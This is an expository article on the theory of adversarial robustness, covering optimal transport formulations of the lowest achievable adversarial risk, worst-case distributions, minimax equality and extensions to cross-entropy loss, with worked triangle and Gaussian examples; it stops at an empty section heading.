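# Worst-case adversarial examples and robustness benchmarks for restricted model families

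## Robust training and the choice of model family

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, list other examples, namely stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition and voice commands that humans cannot hear. They also count jailbreaks of large language models.

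Robust training means training a classifier to withstand such alterations. It requires choosing a set of classifiers to search, such as the networks of one architecture, and the resulting model will usually still make some errors under attack. Some of these may come from a poor training run, some from the architecture, and some may be unavoidable for any classifier. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, found a way to compute the unavoidable part. They showed that if the learner may use any classifier at all, the training problem becomes one of optimal transport (the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible), which can be tackled numerically on a finite data set. They also suggested that the solution might help people who train ordinary, restricted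 models.

### Classifiers, losses and the adversary

Suppose inputs $x$ lie in a space with a distance $d$, labels run from 1 to $K$, and a distribution $\mu$ generates pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its true label. In practice $\mu$ is usually a finite data set with equal weight on every point. A hard classifier gives each input one label, while a soft classifier gives a probability to each label, $f(x)=(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x))$, with the probabilities summing to one. Most neural networks are soft classifiers, and people make them hard by taking the label with the largest probability.

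The 0-1 loss is $1-f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true label $y$. For a hard classifier, it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. Most practical training uses the cross-entropy loss, $-\log f_y(x)$. The two losses differ most when a classifier is confidently wrong. If the true label gets probability 0.01, the 0-1 loss is 0.99 and the cross-entropy loss is about 4.6. As that probability goes to zero, the cross-entropy loss grows without limit.

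The adversary has a budget $\varepsilon$ and may replace any input $x$ by any $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$. The true label stays as it was. This is a modelling choice, and a sensible one as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough that a slightly altered cat is still a cat. The adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected loss when every input moves to the point that hurts the classifier most:

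$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Robust training looks for the $f$ that minimizes this number, which gives a minimum over classifiers of a maximum over perturbations. The order matters because the adversary chooses the perturbations knowing which classifier the learner has committed to.

The smallest interesting case has two data points, a cat and a dog, each with weight one half. If they are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some classifier labels both correctly wherever the adversary moves them. If they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other in ordinary Euclidean space, the adversary can move both to the midpoint. The classifier then receives a single input that is a cat half the time and a dog half the time. Its two probabilities sum to one, so its 0-1 risk is at least 1/2 and its cross-entropy risk is at least $\log 2\approx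 0.69$, however large the network is.

Without an adversary, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier, which picks the most probable label at each input and can always be hard. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, showed that under the 0-1 loss some hard classifier is still optimal against an adversary when there are two labels. With three labels, a soft classifier can do better. In one example, three equally weighted points with different labels lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the adversary can move each point by up to $\varepsilon=0.55$. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around any two points overlap, but no location lies in all three balls, because the centre is about 0.58 from each corner. A hard classifier can protect at most one point completely, so its adversarial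 risk is at least 2/3. A soft classifier that splits its probability evenly wherever two balls overlap has a risk of 1/2, and a 2022 paper by García Trillos and colleagues proved that no classifier has a lower risk in this example. The theory therefore uses soft classifiers throughout.

### Moving points and moving distributions

The formula above perturbs the data one point at a time. The optimal transport results start from a different description, in which the adversary replaces the whole distribution $\mu$ by another distribution $\tilde\mu$:

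$$\inf_f\ \sup_{\tilde\mu:\,W_\infty(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\tilde\mu}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big].$$

The condition $W_\infty(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\varepsilon$ means that one can turn $\mu$ into $\tilde\mu$ without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$ or changing any label. The adversary may split a data point, sending parts of its weight to different places.

For a fixed classifier, the extra freedom does not help the adversary. A permitted $\tilde\mu$ only sends each point's mass to places within $\varepsilon$ of it, where the loss is at most the point-by-point maximum, so the distributional risk cannot exceed the pointwise adversarial risk. It cannot be smaller either, because moving each point to its own worst location (or arbitrarily close to it) produces a permitted $\tilde\mu$. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains a short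 proof along these lines for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values.

In the general case, the supremum over a ball can be so irregular a function that its average is undefined, even when the classifier is well-behaved. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares the definitions in use and determines when they agree. In Euclidean space, the point-by-point risk equals the distributional risk whenever the loss is a Lebesgue measurable function of the input, which holds for any classifier one could write down in practice. On a finite data set, the point-by-point average is a finite sum, and the two forms agree without further conditions on the loss.

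On finite data, it can still matter whether the adversary may move a point by exactly $\varepsilon$ or only by less. If the cat and the dog lie exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart, an adversary who may move points the full distance $\varepsilon$ forces a 0-1 risk of 1/2, while one limited to smaller moves cannot force any. García Trillos and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable risks under the two conventions differ for at most countably many values of $\varepsilon$. At those values, however, the lowest achievable risk can jump. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally weighted points in which shifting one point outwards, by however little, drops it from 2/3 to 1/3. When $\varepsilon$ matches a distance in the data, it is probably worth computing the risk at a slightly different $\varepsilon$ too.

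The distributional form also defines a worst-case distribution, a permitted $\tilde\mu$ on which the best classifier's loss is as large as possible. In the cat and dog example, it puts both animals at the midpoint. It differs from an attack on one particular classifier because the adversary could announce it in advance without helping the learner. García Trillos and colleagues proved that under the 0-1 loss, when the learner may use any measurable soft classifier, such a distribution exists together with a classifier that is the best reply to it, and neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

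### Ordinary adversarial training

Practitioners normally alternate between attacking the current model and updating its parameters, rather than computing a worst-case distribution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method standard. Its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each training input, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the $\varepsilon$-ball if it has left it, and repeats this several times. Training then updates the parameters as usual, but on the perturbed inputs instead of the clean ones, and the attack on the next batch uses the updated model. An older one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes less compute, but it underestimates how vulnerable models are, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness*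 (2026) recounts. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes the basic scheme as the dominant defence, and the leading entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, add to it either synthetic training data or a penalty on differences between clean and perturbed predictions.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not easily find much worse points, but they noted that it does not rule out isolated ones. Risk measured with PGD can therefore underestimate the model's adversarial risk, and comparisons with any theoretical minimum have to allow for that.

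Their best networks in 2017 kept an accuracy of more than 89% under the strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. These numbers are old, but they show the difficulty. Nobody can tell from a figure like 46% alone whether a better network was available, or whether the adversary was allowed to change the photographs enough to make many of them indistinguishable.

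### The model family and the lowest possible risk

The model family $\mathcal G$ is the set of classifiers that the learner may choose from. It might contain every network of one architecture, with one member for each setting of the weights, or it might contain the functions of a kernel space, which are weighted sums of similarities to the data points. The choice of $\mathcal G$ affects robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which makes sense if the boundary between classes has to bend around whole balls instead of single points.

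Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all measurable soft classifiers, where measurability is a mild technical condition that makes averages well defined. Kim and Kwon call the problem over $\mathcal F$ with the 0-1 loss a "toy model" of practical adversarial training. The simplification helps considerably because $\mathcal F$ is convex (the average of two soft classifiers is also a soft classifier) and the 0-1 loss is linear in the classifier's probabilities. A family of networks is generally not convex, since the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of a network of the same size.

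Write $R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)$ for the unrestricted optimum, the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier in $\mathcal F$ can reach or approach, and $R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)$ for the restricted optimum, the same quantity over $\mathcal G$. Every member of $\mathcal G$ is also a member of $\mathcal F$. Hence

$$R_\varepsilon(g)\ \ge\ R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G,$$

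$$\text{and so}\quad R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal G)=\inf_{g\in\mathcal G}R_\varepsilon(g)\ \ge\ R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F).$$

The argument makes no assumptions about networks, kernels or the shape of the loss, but both sides must refer to the same data distribution, distance, budget and loss. For instance, an unrestricted optimum computed on a training set bounds adversarial risk on that set, but the bound may not hold for a different set of test images.

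The gap between the restricted and unrestricted optima depends on the budget as well as on the family. Suppose three equally weighted points lie on a line, with label A at $-1$, label B at 0 and label A again at 1, and let $\mathcal G$ contain the hard classifiers that cut the line once and give one label to each side. Under the 0-1 loss with $\varepsilon=0.25$, the adversary cannot bring any two points together, so the unrestricted optimum is 0. A single cut must still get one of the three points wrong, so the restricted optimum is 1/3. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary can bring the middle point together with either neighbour, and the best any classifier can do is answer A everywhere, with risk 1/3. A single cut placed far to one side of all three points gives the same answers, so the two optima are equal at this budget.

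### Two proposals

In the closing section of their 2022 preprint, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, García Trillos and colleagues proposed two uses for the unrestricted solution when working with restricted families such as neural networks and kernel-based classifiers. The worst-case distribution could supply adversarial examples for training the restricted model, and the unrestricted optimum could serve as a benchmark for robust training within any family. They gave each proposal a single clause and listed both as future work.

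The benchmark follows from the inequality above, so it is valid for every model family, but how informative it is depends on how close a good model can get to it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) states the inequality explicitly, calls the bound a "useful benchmark" and extends the computation from the 0-1 loss to cross-entropy and other losses.

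There is no comparable support for using the worst-case examples as training data. The worst-case distribution is the adversary's best choice when the learner may use any classifier, but a particular network may have different weak spots. In the three-point example at $\varepsilon=0.25$, no perturbation hurts the best unrestricted classifier, so the unperturbed data already count as a worst case, and training on them gives the learner no adversarial information. PGD, by contrast, computes new attacks against the current model at every update. Experiments and further theory are needed to determine whether a fixed set of examples can replace or supplement PGD.

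To try both proposals on a real data set, one would first have to solve the unrestricted problem, then extract perturbed examples from the solution and train a member of $\mathcal G$ on them. One would then compare that model's adversarial risk with the unrestricted optimum and, if a gap remains, look for its cause.

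## The lowest risk any classifier can reach, and the distribution that forces it

### Two classes as a matching problem

Suppose the data contain only cats and dogs. As in the two-point example, the adversary can move a cat and a dog to the same point if they lie at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and any classifier's 0-1 losses on the pair then add up to at least 1. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used this observation to derive an exact formula for the lowest risk in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

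Given $n$ cats and $n$ dogs of equal weight, we draw a line between each cat and dog that perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$ can move to the same point. A matching is a set of lines with no endpoint in common. If the largest matching has $M$ lines, every classifier has a loss of at least 1 on each matched pair, and so at least $M$ in total. Some classifier achieves this bound. By the König–Egerváry theorem, some set of $M$ points includes an endpoint of every line. Once those points are removed, no line remains, so a classifier can correctly label everything within $\varepsilon$ of the remaining points. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore $M/(2n)$.

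The largest matching can be much smaller than the number of dangerous pairs. If one cat lies close to two dogs and a second cat is far from both, there are two dangerous pairs, but both include the first cat, so the largest matching has only one pair. A classifier can misclassify that cat and get the other three animals right, for a risk of 1/4.

Bhagoji and colleagues state the result as a transport problem, which covers continuous distributions as well. Suppose that moving mass from the cat distribution to the dog distribution is free between points that can meet and costs 1 per unit of mass otherwise. If $T$ is the lowest total cost and the two classes are equally frequent, then

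$$R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)=\frac{1-T}{2}.$$

The risk is 0 when the adversary cannot pair any cat with a dog ($T=1$) and 1/2 when it can pair them all ($T=0$). In the four-animal example above, it can pair half the cat mass with dog mass, so $T=1/2$ and the risk is again 1/4. Pydi and Jog's paper on the definitions of adversarial risk extends this analysis with more detailed results on when optimal strategies exist.

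If the classes differ in size, some of the larger class must stay unpaired. Kim and Kwon describe this case as optimal partial transport, in which the adversary also chooses how much mass to pair. With a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, the lowest risk is the largest mass the adversary can take from each class and pair within $2\varepsilon$. If 60% of the data are cats, 40% are dogs and every cat can meet every dog, the risk is 0.4, and no classifier does better than one that always predicts "cat".

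Bhagoji and colleagues also solved one continuous case, in which the two classes are equally frequent Gaussians with the same covariance and opposite means. The adversary's best attack moves the classes towards each other, shifting every point in one class by a fixed vector and every point in the other by the opposite vector. A linear classifier is an optimal response. In one dimension, with means at $-1$ and $1$ and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest error is about 0.16 without an adversary and about 0.31 with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.5$. On data like these, the best linear classifier at each budget does as well as any classifier can. But in higher dimensions the best linear classifier may change with the budget, so one that is optimal on clean data can be a poor choice under attack.

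### Covering the perturbed classes

Three classes make the problem more complicated. The adversary can sometimes move three points to the same place, and when a point has several possible partners, the adversary has to divide that point's weight among them.

García Trillos and colleagues begin with an easier game, in which the adversary moves first and the learner sees the perturbed data before choosing a classifier. Here $\mu_i$ is the part of the data distribution with label $i$, so its total mass is the frequency of class $i$, and $\tilde\mu_i$ is the same class after the attack. The learner's best reply is to predict, at each location, the class with the most mass there. Its accuracy is the sum, over all locations, of the largest class mass.

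This sum has a useful geometric description. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest measure that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_i$ everywhere. If one draws the perturbed classes as curves over a line, $\lambda$ is their upper outline. Its total mass, $\lambda(\mathcal X)$, is exactly the learner's accuracy. The adversary wants that accuracy to be low, so it looks for a perturbation that a small $\lambda$ can cover:

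$$B^*=\min_{\lambda,\tilde\mu_1,\dots,\tilde\mu_K}\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X):\ \lambda\ge\tilde\mu_i\ \text{ and }\ W_\infty(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } i\Big\}.$$

The adversary keeps $\lambda$ small by moving different classes onto the same points, since mass that several classes share counts only once in $\lambda$. If all $K$ classes have equal mass and the adversary can make them coincide, $\lambda$ has mass $1/K$ and the learner can do no better than guessing.

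García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. The ordinary Wasserstein barycenter problem is to find a single distribution, a kind of average, that minimizes the total transport cost to several given ones. Here $\lambda$ need not be a probability distribution, each class has to be transported onto only part of it, and its total mass counts toward the quantity to minimize. Their theory also allows an adversary who has no fixed budget but is penalized for the distance moved, in which case the quantity to minimize includes the transport costs as well as $\lambda(\mathcal X)$.

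### Why the order of play does not matter

In the actual robust training problem, the learner moves first. A learner who sees the attack before choosing a classifier does at least as well, so $1-B^*$ is at most the true optimum $R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)$. The benchmark requires the two to be equal.

On a finite data set, one can prove this with linear programming. An interaction is a set of data points with different labels that the adversary can move to one common location within the budget. For bookkeeping, count a single point as an interaction too. Let $w_z$ be the weight of data point $z$. The adversary chooses, for each interaction $S$, an amount $m_S$ of mass to take from every member of $S$ and stack at their common location. It has to use up each point's weight exactly:

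$$\min_{m\ge 0}\ \sum_S m_S\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{S\ni z}m_S=w_z\ \text{ for every data point } z.$$

The learner classifies at most $m_S$ of the stack correctly, however many classes the stack contains, so the sum is an upper limit on the learner's accuracy.

The learner's side of the problem concerns guarantees. For a given classifier, let $g_z$ be the lowest probability that it gives to the true label of $z$ anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $z$. Points that can meet have to share one unit of probability at the meeting place, so their guarantees cannot add up to more than 1. The best conceivable guarantees solve

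$$\max_{g\ge 0}\ \sum_z w_z\,g_z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in S}g_z\le 1\ \text{ for every interaction } S.$$

For any set of guarantees that meets these constraints, some classifier achieves them. At a location $\tilde x$, this classifier gives label $i$ a probability equal to the largest $g_z$ among the class-$i$ data points within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde x$, or zero if there are none. The points that supply these values have different labels and are all within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde x$, so they form an interaction, and the probabilities add up to at most 1. Any remaining probability can be split among the labels in any way.

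The two programs are duals of each other, and linear programming duality makes their optimal values equal. The learner can therefore commit first, reveal its classifier, and still reach the accuracy $B^*$ that it would have reached by moving second. Hence

$$R_\varepsilon^*(\mathcal F)=1-B^*.$$

The proof assumes that any soft classifier is allowed, because a network of fixed size may not be able to provide the required guarantees everywhere the balls overlap.

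General distributions need more care. The expected 0-1 loss is linear in both the classifier and the attack, and both players choose from convex sets, which is the usual setting for a minimax theorem (one that lets us swap the minimum and the maximum). Such theorems also require some compactness, so García Trillos and colleagues first replace the hard budget with a bounded, smoothly varying cost of moving and apply Sion's minimax theorem to a related transport problem. They then let a sequence of these costs increase towards the hard budget's cost, which is zero up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, and prove that the equality still holds in the limit.

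When the values agree, an optimal classifier $f^*$ and an optimal attack $\tilde\mu^*$ form a saddle point. Writing $R(f,\tilde\mu)$ for the expected loss of $f$ on $\tilde\mu$, this means

$$R(f^*,\tilde\mu)\ \le\ R(f^*,\tilde\mu^*)\ \le\ R(f,\tilde\mu^*)$$

for every permitted $\tilde\mu$ and every $f$ in $\mathcal F$. The right-hand inequality is the reason for trying $\tilde\mu^*$ as training data: no classifier of any kind, trained on it in any way, can have a lower expected 0-1 loss on it than the benchmark.

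### The transport form and the classifier it yields

García Trillos and colleagues also rewrite the covering problem as a multimarginal optimal transport problem. Ordinary optimal transport couples two distributions, while the multimarginal kind couples several, in this case $K$ copies of the data distribution. The coupling groups data points into tuples of length $K$. Since the adversary often wants to group fewer than $K$ points, every copy contains a "ghost" element with half the total mass, which fills the empty places. The cost of a tuple is the accuracy $B^*$ that the learner could reach if the tuple's real points, with weight $1/K$ each, were the entire data set. The minimum total cost is half of $B^*$ for the full data.

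The cat and the dog from the introduction, with weight 1/2 each and within reach of each other, provide an easy check. The adversary pairs the cat with the dog in both orders, with mass 1/4 each, and pairs ghost with ghost for the remaining mass of 1/2. A cat–dog tuple has cost 1/2 and a ghost–ghost tuple has cost 0, so the total cost is 1/4, which gives $B^*=1/2$, as expected. The ghost is unnecessary when there are only two classes.

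This form is convenient because general-purpose transport algorithms already exist for it, and many of them return dual variables along with the coupling. Let $\phi_j^*$ be the optimal dual variables, one function for each of the $K$ copies. They combine into the learner's guarantee for a data point $x$ with label $i$:

$$g_i(x)=\sum_{j\le K}\big[\phi_j^*(x,i)+\phi_j^*(\text{ghost})\big].$$

The optimal classifier is then

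$$f_i^*(\tilde x)=\max\Big\{0,\ \sup_{x\in\operatorname{spt}(\mu_i)}\big[g_i(x)-c(x,\tilde x)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\operatorname{spt}(\mu_i)$ is the support of class $i$ (on a finite data set, simply its data points) and $c(x,\tilde x)$ is the adversary's cost of moving $x$ to $\tilde x$. With a hard budget this cost is 0 or infinity, and the formula reduces to the rule from the linear program, namely the largest guarantee among the class-$i$ points that can reach $\tilde x$. Anyone who implements it should use the corrected version above. The formula in the journal article has the maximum with zero inside the supremum, which under a hard budget gives a value of minus infinity wherever no point of class $i$ can reach. García Trillos and colleagues have since corrected this in the preprint.

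### An equilateral triangle

In this example, the corners of the earlier triangle with sides of length 1 have unequal weights. Corners 1, 2 and 3 have labels 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, respectively. The adversary's options change at two budgets. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the balls around each pair of corners begin to touch, and at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ all three balls reach the centre. García Trillos and colleagues solved the three-point problem for arbitrary weights, and their formulas give the following numbers.

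When the perturbation radius is below 0.5, the balls around any two points don't overlap. A classifier that gives each ball its point's label therefore makes no errors, and the optimal risk is 0.

For radii from 0.5 up to about 0.577, any two balls meet, but all three have no common point. The adversary splits each corner's weight between the overlaps with its two neighbours. It puts 0.25 each of classes 1 and 2 at a point where balls 1 and 2 overlap, 0.15 each of classes 1 and 3 where balls 1 and 3 overlap, and 0.10 each of classes 2 and 3 where balls 2 and 3 overlap. This uses up all the weight: $0.25+0.15=0.40$ for class 1, $0.25+0.10=0.35$ for class 2 and $0.15+0.10=0.25$ for class 3. The covering measure has a mass of $0.25+0.15+0.10=0.5$, so the risk is 0.5.

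One can check directly that neither player can improve on this. Against the adversary's distribution, every occupied location holds two classes in equal amounts. However a classifier divides its probability there, it gets at most half of the mass right, so its risk is at least 0.5. The learner, for its part, can divide its probability evenly between the two labels wherever two balls overlap, and give the rest of each ball its own label. Every data point then gets a probability of at least 1/2 for its true label wherever the adversary sends it, so the risk is at most 0.5. (With these weights, the best hard classifier has a risk of 0.6.)

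In the linear program, all three guarantees are 1/2. The recovery formula therefore gives label 1 a probability of only 1/2 even in the part of ball 1 that no other point can reach. The remaining 1/2 can go to any label without affecting the worst case.

The exact masses matter, even though changing them may not change the optimal classifier's loss. Suppose the adversary divided each corner's weight equally between its two neighbours. The optimal classifier's loss would still be 0.5, but a learner who knew about the attack could predict the heavier class at each meeting point and get $0.20+0.20+0.175=0.575$ of the mass right, for a risk of only 0.425. An attack can thus maximize the optimal classifier's loss without being a worst-case distribution. This is a reason for caution about attacks tuned to one model, however good the model is.

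The solution depends on the weights as well as on where the points lie. If the weights were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 at the same budget, the adversary would merge all of classes 2 and 3 with equal amounts of class 1 and leave the remaining 0.20 of class 1 alone, for a risk of 0.40. It would not merge classes 2 and 3 with each other, although it could. Moving 0.05 of each to a point shared only by those two classes would raise the learner's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65, because the learner would get half of that mass right instead of none. So one cannot find the worst case by merging as many points as possible, and has to solve for the whole data set at once.

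With the original weights and a budget above 0.577, the adversary can move every point to the centre. The learner's best answer is then "1", the most frequent class, which is correct 40% of the time. Always answering "1" guarantees this accuracy against any attack, so the optimal risk stays at 0.6 however large the budget becomes.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

The extension by García Trillos and García Trillos covers losses that are convex in the predicted probabilities, provided that some prediction has a finite loss under every label. For cross-entropy with a hard budget, the learner's program on a finite data set becomes

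$$\min_{\psi>0}\ -\sum_z w_z\log\psi_z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{z\in S}\psi_z\le1\ \text{ for every interaction } S.$$

The variable $\psi_z$ is again the probability that the classifier guarantees to the true label of $z$. The linear constraints are also the same, because which guarantees are compatible depends on the geometry of the data and not on the loss. The logarithm makes the objective nonlinear, but it is still convex.

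The adversary's side changes in an instructive way. The optimal cross-entropy risk equals

$$1-\inf_{\lambda,\tilde\mu_1,\dots,\tilde\mu_K}\Big\{\lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_{i=1}^K\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\mu_i\,|\,\lambda)\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tilde\mu_i\,|\,\lambda)=\int\log\frac{d\tilde\mu_i}{d\lambda}\,d\tilde\mu_i,$$

where the $\tilde\mu_i$ range over the permitted perturbations as before. The strict requirement that $\lambda$ cover every class has given way to a Kullback–Leibler term, which penalizes $\lambda$ for being small where a class has mass. For a fixed attack, setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero shows that the best $\lambda$ is the sum of the perturbed classes, where the 0-1 loss called for their upper outline. Substituting this back leaves the average entropy of the label given the perturbed input. In other words, a cross-entropy adversary tries to leave as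 much uncertainty about the label as it can, while a 0-1 adversary only tries to make the most likely label as unlikely as possible.

The optimal classifier takes a form familiar from neural networks, whose last layer usually turns scores into probabilities with a softmax (it exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum). García Trillos and García Trillos derive

$$f_i^*(\tilde x)=\frac{\exp s_i(\tilde x)}{\sum_j \exp s_j(\tilde x)},\qquad s_i(\tilde x)=\sup_{x\in\operatorname{spt}(\mu_i)}\big[\log\psi_i(x)-c(x,\tilde x)\big].$$

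With a hard budget, $\exp s_i(\tilde x)$ is the largest guarantee among the class-$i$ points that can reach $\tilde x$, and the softmax rescales these numbers to sum to 1. If the adversary instead incurs a penalty proportional to distance, $c(x,\tilde x)=d(x,\tilde x)/\tau$, each predicted probability changes by at most $1/\tau$ per unit of distance, so the optimal classifier is smooth even without a smoothness constraint.

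In the middle case of the triangle, the two classes have equal mass at each meeting point, so every classifier has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$ on the adversary's distribution. The classifier that guarantees every point a probability of at least 1/2 on its correct class has a cross-entropy of at most $\ln 2$. The optimum is therefore $\ln 2\approx0.693$, with the same saddle point as for the 0-1 loss.

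Above 0.577 the optimal classifier changes. Always answering "1" would now be disastrous, because classes 2 and 3 would get probability zero and an infinite loss. The best guarantees are instead equal to the class weights, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the optimum is the entropy of those weights:

$$-0.40\ln0.40-0.35\ln0.35-0.25\ln0.25\approx1.08.$$

The worst-case distributions can differ too. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversary has more than one optimal choice at this budget. It can move everything to the centre, or it can put only 0.20 of each class there, pair the other 0.15 of class 2 with 0.15 of class 1 at a point between their corners, and pair the other 0.05 of class 3 with 0.05 of class 1 at a point between theirs. Either way, the learner can get only 0.40 of the mass right. But its best cross-entropy on the second distribution is about 0.94, compared with 1.08 when everything is at the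 centre, because two classes in equal shares leave less uncertainty than three. Someone who wants worst-case examples for cross-entropy training should therefore solve the cross-entropy problem, or at least check which of the 0-1 solutions they have.

A benchmark for the 0-1 loss is nevertheless valid for cross-entropy. For any probability $v$ between 0 and 1, $-\log v\ge 1-v$, so the adversarial cross-entropy risk of every classifier is at least its adversarial 0-1 risk, which is at least the 0-1 optimum. The bound is loose because the two sides are equal only at $v=1$, and the gap grows quickly as $v$ falls. In the triangle, it gives 0.5 where the true cross-entropy optimum is 0.693, and 0.6 where the true optimum is 1.08. Jensen's inequality gives a tighter bound with no extra computation. If the 0-1 optimum is $R^*$, no classifier has an adversarial cross-entropy risk below $-\log(1-R^*)$.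 This bound is 0.693 when $R^*=0.5$, which is exact, and about 0.92 when $R^*=0.6$, which is still too low.

García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses that lies between these two. For $0\le\alpha<1$, the loss is

$$\ell_\alpha(v)=\frac{1-v^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

which is the 0-1 loss at $\alpha=0$ and approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha$ goes to 1. Since the loss rises with $\alpha$, the optimum for any smaller $\alpha$ is a valid lower bound for any larger one. The constraints on the guarantees stay the same throughout.

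To see how much the loss matters on less tidy data, they drew 20 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane and solved the problem for a range of budgets. The optimal risk rose with the budget until the adversary could confuse all three classes completely, where it reached 2/3 for the 0-1 loss and $\ln3\approx1.10$ for cross-entropy. In this small example, the optimal classifiers for the two losses at $\varepsilon=1$ gave probabilities at the data points that differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between classes, where points interact. There, the cross-entropy classifier seemed to favour each point's own label.

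### Existence and measurability

On a finite data set under the 0-1 loss, both players have optimal strategies because the linear programs have solutions and the classifier built from the guarantees is measurable. It is measurable because it takes finitely many values on regions defined by the $\varepsilon$-balls. The cross-entropy program also has a solution, and the softmax classifier is measurable for the same reason.

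For general distributions, García Trillos and colleagues proved that the covering problem has a solution as long as closed balls in the input space are compact, which is true in Euclidean space. The adversary therefore has an optimal attack under the 0-1 loss. It is harder to prove that an optimal classifier exists. With infinitely many data points, the recovery formula takes a supremum over infinitely many terms, so the resulting classifier $f^*$ may not be Borel measurable, in which case its expected loss may be undefined. They therefore state the saddle-point result for $f^*$ on the condition that it is measurable, which they can confirm when the cost of moving is continuous or the data are finite. The continuous case doesn't cover the hard budget, but their later paper on existence showed that the hard-budget problem also has an optimal soft classifier under the 0-1 loss. With two classes,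 Bhagoji and colleagues had already shown that a hard classifier attains the minimum.

The cross-entropy theory is a little less complete. The equality between the learner's program and the optimal risk holds for general distributions, so the benchmark is sound. The formula for the classifier again requires assuming measurability, and García Trillos and García Trillos note that existence needs more care under a hard budget.

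### Uniqueness

Optimal strategies are often not unique under a hard budget. The loss doesn't depend on a classifier's values further than $\varepsilon$ from all the data, so two optimal classifiers can disagree completely there. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that this is true even for cross-entropy, although strict convexity of the loss would normally suggest a single solution. The optimal values inside the balls are not always unique either, as the leftover probability in the triangle shows. The attack is also not unique, because the adversary can usually choose among many meeting places in an overlap and, above 0.577, how much mass to send to the centre.

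In a zero-sum game, any optimal classifier forms a saddle point with any optimal attack, so every solution gives the same benchmark. The training data they produce can still differ, because two optimal attacks can move the same examples to quite different places.

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon obtained a unique optimal attack by changing the adversary's cost function. Their adversary may move a point any distance, but each move has a cost, for example $(d(x,\tilde x)/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. As $p$ grows, this approaches the hard budget, because the cost tends to zero for moves shorter than $\varepsilon$ and to infinity for longer ones. The optimal attack is unique for any number of classes if the cost is strictly convex in the displacement and meets some growth conditions, and if every class has a probability density with connected support.

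Their result for classifiers is narrower. With two classes, the optimal classifier is unique if the adversary leaves some mass of at least one class unpaired. If it pairs everything, the dual variables are unique only up to adding a constant to one class and subtracting it from the other. They do not prove a corresponding result for three or more classes, but they do show that solutions are stable in a weaker sense. As data distributions converge to a limit, some subsequence of optimal classifiers and attacks converges to an optimal pair for that limit.

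Kim and Kwon motivate the change of cost with the three-point example, in which a tiny shift of one point makes the optimal risk under a hard budget drop from 2/3 to 1/3. Before the shift, the three classes can meet at exactly one location, and the worst-case distribution is unique because all the mass has to go there. They argue that every optimal classifier must give each class a probability of 1/3 at that location, and that the classifiers for the shifted data therefore cannot converge to an optimal one. This seems to be a mistake, because a classifier that always answers "1" also has an adversarial risk of 2/3 and so is optimal too. The sudden drop in risk is real, though, and is enough to show that their stability results cannot hold in full for the hard budget.

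The uniqueness theorem requires a density, so it does not cover finite data sets, the case that matters most for computation. With a finite sample and a hard budget, there may be many worst-case distributions. A solver returns one of them, and a different solver may return another.

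## Computing the worst-case distribution from a finite data set

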